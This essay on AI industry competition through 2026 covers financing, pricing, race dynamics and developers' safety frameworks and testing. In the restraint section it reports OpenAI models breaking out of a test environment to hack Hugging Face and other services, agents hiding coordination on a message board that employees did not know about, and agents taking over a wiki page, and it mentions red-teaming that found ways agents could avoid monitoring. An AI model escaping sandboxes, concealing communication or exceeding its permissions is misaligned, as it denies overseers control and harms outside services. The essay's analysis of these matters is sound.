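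Some of that money pays for things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. Most of it doesn't go to developers competing for the lead, since Microsoft and Amazon largely build computers for other companies to rent, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

By the end of September, Anthropic had committed to spend $895.4 billion, mostly on computing. That is about thirteen years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. Adding this to the technology companies' spending would count some machines twice, because the computers Anthropic commits to rent from Google also appear in Google's spending when Google builds them.

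Much of the money is borrowed. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports the Bank of England's estimate that the largest cloud companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice the 2025 total. That is about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. The cloud companies' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments together exceed $4 trillion. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque".

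Shareholders have been just as willing. Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each on 19 November, raising about $81 billion in the largest public offering ever. The previous record was SpaceX's $75 billion in June, and no other offering had raised $27 billion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading. OpenAI, meanwhile, was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round. Forlini reports that OpenAI expected to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026 and had $130 billion left, enough for almost three years at that rate.

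Share prices and bond sales reflect what investors expect to earn, and those expectations can be wrong. In late November, the companies in the Nasdaq index lost more than $4 trillion of value in one week before partly recovering. Debt has a more lasting effect on how developers can behave. A company that has promised to pay for computers until the 2030s needs revenue to arrive on time, whatever its leaders think about the speed of progress.

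Google is less exposed financially than the others. It relies least on debt of the big cloud companies, according to Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race*. Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis said in January that his lab felt no immediate pressure to make "knee-jerk decisions" about advertising. OpenAI began testing ads the following month.

### Prices for the same ability

Developers charge by the token, a piece of text that averages somewhat less than a word. In November, OpenAI priced GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, which is 20% less than GPT-6 Astra and the same as Anthropic charges for Fable 5.2.

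Models with the same price per token can cost very different amounts to use. In the Artificial Analysis tests, Fable 5.2 wrote nearly four times as many tokens as the typical model and cost $26.54 per task. The cost of finishing a task at a given level of ability is a better measure than the price per token. A few months after GPT-6 Astra came out, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol matched it at about 15% of the cost per task.

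Open-weight models add to the pressure. Mozilla reported in September that the best of them cost 60% as much as the leading proprietary model. Cloutier and colleagues describe the resulting fear among investors that people may stop paying extra for the best model if a free one is nearly as good.

Prices would have fallen even without rivals, because better methods and chips make each answer cheaper to produce. But a company without rivals could have kept the savings. Anthropic told investors that price cuts on new models and discounts in contracts had reduced its third-quarter revenue by about $600 million compared with the second. Without them, its revenue would have grown by $6 billion instead of $5.4 billion. It made these cuts while it was so short of computers that it was renting them at high short-term rates. A seller with more customers than it can serve normally has little reason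 to cut prices unless those customers could go elsewhere.

### Fear or demand

Companies can compete hard for customers without racing, because a race has to involve fear of a rival. Most of the figures above also fit a simpler explanation, that companies build more because more people want to buy.

There is a good case for the simpler account. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew 3.5-fold in the first eight months of 2026, whereas the four big technology companies took two years to nearly triple their spending. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, found very strong demand for AI in the October results of Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon. Microsoft reduced its planned spending by $5 billion that month because suppliers were late. Anthropic made an operating loss in the third quarter mainly because its customers needed more computing than it had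 arranged in advance. Companies with this much demand would be expanding quickly even if they felt no fear.

Rivals' releases, as well as demand, help explain the timing of the alarms. Google declared its code red just after ChatGPT appeared. OpenAI declared its own in late 2025, about two weeks after Google released Gemini 3, and postponed advertising work to focus on improving ChatGPT. It released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, which The Verge reported was earlier in the month than first planned, although OpenAI said the model had been in preparation for a long time. In August 2026 Google was behind again, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote to staff that "we have to accelerate all this work", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*.

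Demand for AI was rising on all three occasions, but each time a rival had moved ahead, and the company that fell behind was the one that hurried. Hassabis's calm remark about knee-jerk decisions fits this pattern, because he made it in January, shortly after Gemini 3 had taken the lead. Three episodes are not many, and journalists hear about dramatic memos more often than dull ones. But the strict definition of a race requires this kind of evidence, which spending figures cannot provide.

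Developers are not under equal pressure to lead. Micah Hill-Smith, a co-founder of Artificial Analysis, told Nolan that having the best model was "pretty existential" for OpenAI and Anthropic, because they have little else to sell. He thought Google could do very well without leading, because it has its search engine, its cloud business and its own chips. If he is right, Google has the least to lose by holding back. However, it has reorganised its AI research twice to catch up.

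Google also has an unusual financial interest in the success of a rival, because it is both a supplier to Anthropic and a shareholder. In the race model, such a stake would count as lower enmity. It may be the closest thing in the industry to the shared rewards that Askell and her colleagues thought would make cooperation easier. But this shared interest came from an investment, not from any promise to wait. In late November Google released another model, Neon, which was soon taking customers from Google's competitors.

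## Whether competition reduced safety work

Most people who worried about a race before 2022 expected it to reduce safety work. Teams in the race model take fewer precautions when they fear losing, and OpenAI gave a similar warning in its Charter. Some researchers expected developers to be careful out of self-interest, because a powerful AI that went wrong would harm its developers along with everyone else.

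### Why some researchers expected care

In 2019, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, interviewed several fairly optimistic researchers. Its *Conversation with Rohin Shah* contains the fullest version of the argument. Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, guessed there was about a 90% chance that advanced AI would not wipe out humanity by working against it, even without extra effort from people concerned about the far future. The figure was extremely rough and covered only this one kind of disaster. Bergal (2019) called it unusually high in *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism*.

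Shah expected AI to improve gradually, so that systems would fail in small ways before they could fail in catastrophic ones. He expected developers to learn from the small failures and fix their causes, instead of patching the symptoms and redeploying the systems. He thought they would do this because extinction would be as bad for them as for anyone else. As an example, he pointed to the large amount of fairness research that followed the discovery that AI systems could be unfair. Companies kept using AI in the meantime, and he thought they were right to, because the benefits outweighed the harm.

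Shah knew that other researchers doubted developers would do more than patch the symptoms. He said that historical case studies, or analyses of how AI researchers deal with problems, could change his mind. In a 2020 summary of the interviews, Bergal wrote that Paul Christiano and Adam Gleave, another Berkeley researcher, were also optimistic partly because they expected problems to be fixed as they arose.

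Teams in the race model fear a shared disaster and still cut corners, so that fear isn't enough to make developers careful. Shah's argument also depends on developers learning from small accidents, but outsiders suffer much of the harm from those, so a developer has less reason to fix the causes thoroughly.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

A *safety framework* is a developer's published rules on which tests and safeguards must come before it trains or releases a stronger model. Anthropic (2023) called its version a Responsible Scaling Policy and sorted models into safety levels, based on those biologists use for handling dangerous germs. It placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at level 2, meaning the model showed early signs of dangerous abilities but was unlikely to cause a catastrophe. A level 3 model would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or show early signs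 of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help.

Anthropic promised to pause training or delay a release whenever it could build a stronger model but could not yet protect it to the required standard. It planned to test a model each time its effective computing power, which counts better methods as well as more computing, had grown fourfold. It aimed to set the warning threshold low enough that a model crossing it would still need a sixfold increase in effective computing power to become dangerous. A model that crossed the threshold just after one test would therefore be tested again before it became dangerous.

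Anthropic also wrote in a footnote that it would not be acceptable for its models to pose a catastrophic risk just because other companies' models did. It could imagine loosening the rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that it threatened an imminent global catastrophe. It promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026 and had revised it four more times by July. The table compares the first version with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

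| Subject | September 2023 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When Anthropic must pause or delay | Whenever the required safeguards aren't ready | Only in certain situations that depend on its competitors, though it would "strongly consider" pausing in others |
| Rivals' dangerous models | No reason to accept the same danger | Can help to justify going ahead, if Anthropic explains this in a risk report |
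| Strictest safeguards | Anthropic would adopt them alone | Anthropic recommends them to the whole industry |

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available before they finished. The American government had moved slowly on safety and cared more about competitiveness. No single company could put some of the strictest safeguards in place alone, and the research organisation RAND had described its highest standard for protecting a model from theft as "currently not possible".

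Anthropic discussed competition most directly in the policy itself, where it argued that if one developer paused while others carried on with weaker protections, the least careful would set the pace and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It added that this had not yet happened. Semafor quoted an executive who said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Firstpost, Anthropic also blamed "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

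This is the clearest documented case of a leading developer weakening a safety rule because of its rivals. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* found that Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause, which was a promise about future conduct, but had not lowered any of its existing safeguards. Competition was only one of the reasons. Anthropic also had ambiguous tests and a security standard it could not meet, and it would have had both problems without rivals.

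Anthropic made three new promises that depend on its competitors:

- If it has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will match their precautions, and delay if necessary.
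- If a competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at no greater cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

None of these promises obliges Anthropic to delay in a close race with a careless competitor, the situation people worried about most before 2022. A clear lead is also hard to claim when the next company is about a week behind by release date, as OpenAI was in November 2026. That month, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its share sale that, based on what it expected from future models, it had met its threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research. The policy uses the same threshold to define a highly capable model, so these promises may soon matter in practice.

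### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI had already made some of its requirements depend on rivals in April 2025. Its Preparedness Framework tracks dangerous abilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A "High" ability could make an existing route to severe harm easier, and a "Critical" one could open a route that didn't exist before. OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before it releases a model with a High ability, and while it is still developing a model with a Critical one.

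OpenAI announced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it might adjust its safety requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It can then relax the requirements only if it judges that doing so won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, publicly acknowledges the change, and keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

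A reasonable argument for this is that if anyone can download a model that gives detailed help with cyberattacks, blocking the same help in ChatGPT protects few people and deprives honest security researchers of a useful tool.

But the clause also gives the least careful developer some influence over everyone else. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of attempts at misuse and a rival's stop 40%. OpenAI could weaken its safeguards until they stop only 50% and still be more protective than the rival. The condition about overall risk should prevent this if the extra misuse would do real harm, but OpenAI decides for itself whether the condition holds. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, and Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, was among those who responded.

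OpenAI doesn't seem to have used the clause. So far, the clause is evidence that the company expected competition to put pressure on its safeguards, but not that the pressure has weakened them.

### Testing time and late reports

The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025, a few days before OpenAI published the new framework, that the company was giving staff and outside testers only days to evaluate its latest models, down from several months. Eight people familiar with the process thought the tests had become less thorough as OpenAI hurried to keep its competitive edge. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them, and still tested its models thoroughly, especially for catastrophic risks.

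The Decoder also noted that the new framework came soon after these reports. In its announcement, OpenAI said that it was improving its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. It had therefore built automated tests that could "keep up with this faster cadence", and it said that experts would still do slower, deeper studies.

The *Washington Post* had similarly reported in July 2024 that OpenAI squeezed safety tests of its GPT-4o model into one week to meet a launch date. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners but admitted the launch had been stressful for its teams. It had launched the model the day before Google's annual developer conference, which suggests competition influenced the date, though companies also choose launch dates for publicity.

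Some safety reports have also been late or missing. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety documentation about three weeks later. Google said that the first release was experimental and that it had already done the safety testing. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a separate safety report, saying the model didn't need one because it wasn't at the frontier. Outsiders can't check a company's safety tests without a report, but a missing report doesn't prove that the company skipped them.

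These accounts make it likely that testing time per release fell sharply at OpenAI, and the company didn't deny it. It is harder to tell whether the total amount of testing fell. Two weeks on each of 15 models adds up to 30 weeks of testing, which is more than six months on one model. Automation also lets a company run more tests in less time, and a small update needs less study than a new model. But automated tests find only the problems that somebody thought to look for. If a dangerous ability takes two months to discover, a series of one-week tests could miss it every time. Microsoft's hurried Bing launch is a simpler case, because the company had to restrict the chatbot within days.

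### Restraint under competition

In July 2026 some of OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services. OpenAI also found early evidence that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have Critical abilities in cybersecurity. It then paused some of its training. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) called this the first time the company had paused any part of its AI development over safety.

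OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold when it published the post on 18 August. It also isolated its training environments more strictly and extended its monitoring. Staff are expected to pause the monitored activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring needed roughly 20% as much computing as the activity it covered.

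This is good evidence for Shah's view. OpenAI accepted delay and expense to deal with the cause of a failure short of catastrophe, after Anthropic had overtaken it in revenue. Two weeks is a meaningful delay when leading models come out about a week apart. OpenAI's rules also seem to have had some effect, because they required safeguards during development once a model reached the Critical level.

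The same episode is also evidence that OpenAI had been doing too little safety work. Forlini reports that OpenAI's AI agents had cooperated for months by leaving one another notes on a message board that employees didn't know about. Shah had found it strange to think that developers would miss an AI deliberately hiding information from them. OpenAI had monitored only the work it considered riskiest. According to Fortune (2026), it also failed to disclose another incident in which a group of its agents took over a German wiki page.

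The pause was also narrow, as OpenAI continued other research and work on customer products. By mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 working days of AI agent effort for every day of human work, so research was speeding up even while some training had stopped. On 1 September OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model met the Critical threshold and needed stronger safeguards. GPT-6 Astra was on sale by late October.

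Anthropic has also restricted its releases. In April 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so they could find and fix security flaws before models with similar abilities became common. This probably cost it revenue, although it also lacked enough computers to serve more customers.

The Chinese developer Moonshot made a different sacrifice in October 2026, when it removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. This reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, as The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Moonshot planned to let anyone download the model, and a developer can't withdraw or monitor downloaded copies, so changing the training was one of the few precautions available. But the previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up only about a sixth of the possible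 improvement and still released a model that was far better at hacking than its last one. Most customers wouldn't have missed the lost ability, so Moonshot probably lost little business.

Leading developers also let outsiders examine them more closely in 2026. In October Anthropic gave six people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced similar arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, covering its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the assessors to delay publication.

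METR's October report, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, had already described several ways an agent could avoid OpenAI's monitoring, and found that nobody was monitoring reinforcement learning runs when the tests began. OpenAI had invited METR to publish such findings, which a company that cared only about speed would not do. But the assessors still work within limits that the companies set, and they cannot stop a release.

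Competition may have spread some safety practices. Anthropic hoped that its 2023 policy would start a "race to the top", in which companies tried to match each other's safeguards. It says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, and that some companies copied its method of filtering out requests related to biological weapons. Anthropic is judging its own influence, and the British government was also asking companies for safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. But the frameworks exist, and California, New York and the European Union have since started to require something similar.

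### Who would slow down, and on what condition

When Hassabis and Amodei gave conditional support for a pause at Davos in January 2026, Amodei said that an agreement was so hard to enforce because of rivals abroad. He suggested that if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, the contest would be between him and Hassabis, and he was confident that they could work it out. His view is close to what he had hoped for in 2017, and it is optimistic because it leaves out OpenAI, Meta and xAI.

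The standards body Hassabis proposed that July could help meet his condition that everyone else pause too, because someone other than a competitor would coordinate the slowdown.

Two weeks later, employees of the leading companies made a more modest request in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wrote that every company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reported signatures from staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and the number of signatures later reached 1,171. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who signed, wanted the laboratories to start designing such tools voluntarily before the government got involved.

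The letter did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. Mark Zuckerberg objected the same day that talk of an AI apocalypse and centralised control was itself more dangerous, although Meta's chief scientist had signed the letter. Other critics suspected that companies losing their lead were trying to change the rules through regulation.

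In August OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters it was important to start building tools to coordinate the pace of development "across labs and across countries". On 12 September the four biggest laboratories, within nine hours of one another, endorsed slower development even if it meant less growth. Berkowitz (2026) described this in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* as setting aside years of feuds.

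Nobody outside the companies could check whether any of them had slowed down. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all released stronger models by mid-November. They may have done much of the training before the announcement, so the releases don't prove that the companies were insincere. But a company can promise to slow down if everyone else does, and never have to act on it, as long as nobody can tell who has slowed down. Executives also have an interest in blaming competition for a pace they chose. Still, many employees who would lose money in a slowdown signed their names to the same explanation, which makes it more believable.

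### What would isolate the effect of competition

As competition grew, companies published more about safety, hired more people to work on it and admitted more outsiders. They also spent less time testing each release, and one of them dropped a promise to pause. Other things also changed between 2022 and 2026. Models became much more dangerous, which gave companies more reason to test them and more opportunities to fail. Companies used their revenue to fund both safety research and faster development. Governments introduced rules, and researchers learned to automate tests. Any of these changes could have raised or lowered the amount of safety work even without competition.

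The evidence is also selective. Journalists hear from unhappy testers more often than from satisfied ones, and companies announce the pauses they take but not the ones they decide against.

*Race to the Bottom* (2025), by the economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein, separates the effect of competition from other causes in a different field, the study of protein structures. A public database records how long each project took and how accurate the result was. Proteins that looked more important attracted more rivals, and scientists finished those projects sooner but did them less well. The drop in quality was smaller among publicly funded groups that had less to gain from publishing first, so the pressure to be first was probably a large part of the cause, though important proteins may also have been harder to study.

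A similar study of AI would compare models of similar ability from the same company, some of which were being tested when a rival unexpectedly launched a product and some of which were not. The researchers would need the original test plan for each model. If a company planned six weeks of tests for two such models, but cut them to three weeks for one after a rival's launch and completed them for the other, competition would be the likely reason for the cut. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 would be a good model to start with, because it reportedly came out earlier than first planned after Google released Gemini 3.

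The researchers would also have to find out which tests the company dropped and how many of the serious problems that appeared after release those tests would probably have caught. Companies keep most of this information private. Outside assessors who work inside several companies could collect it if their agreements let them see the plans each company made before its rival's launch.
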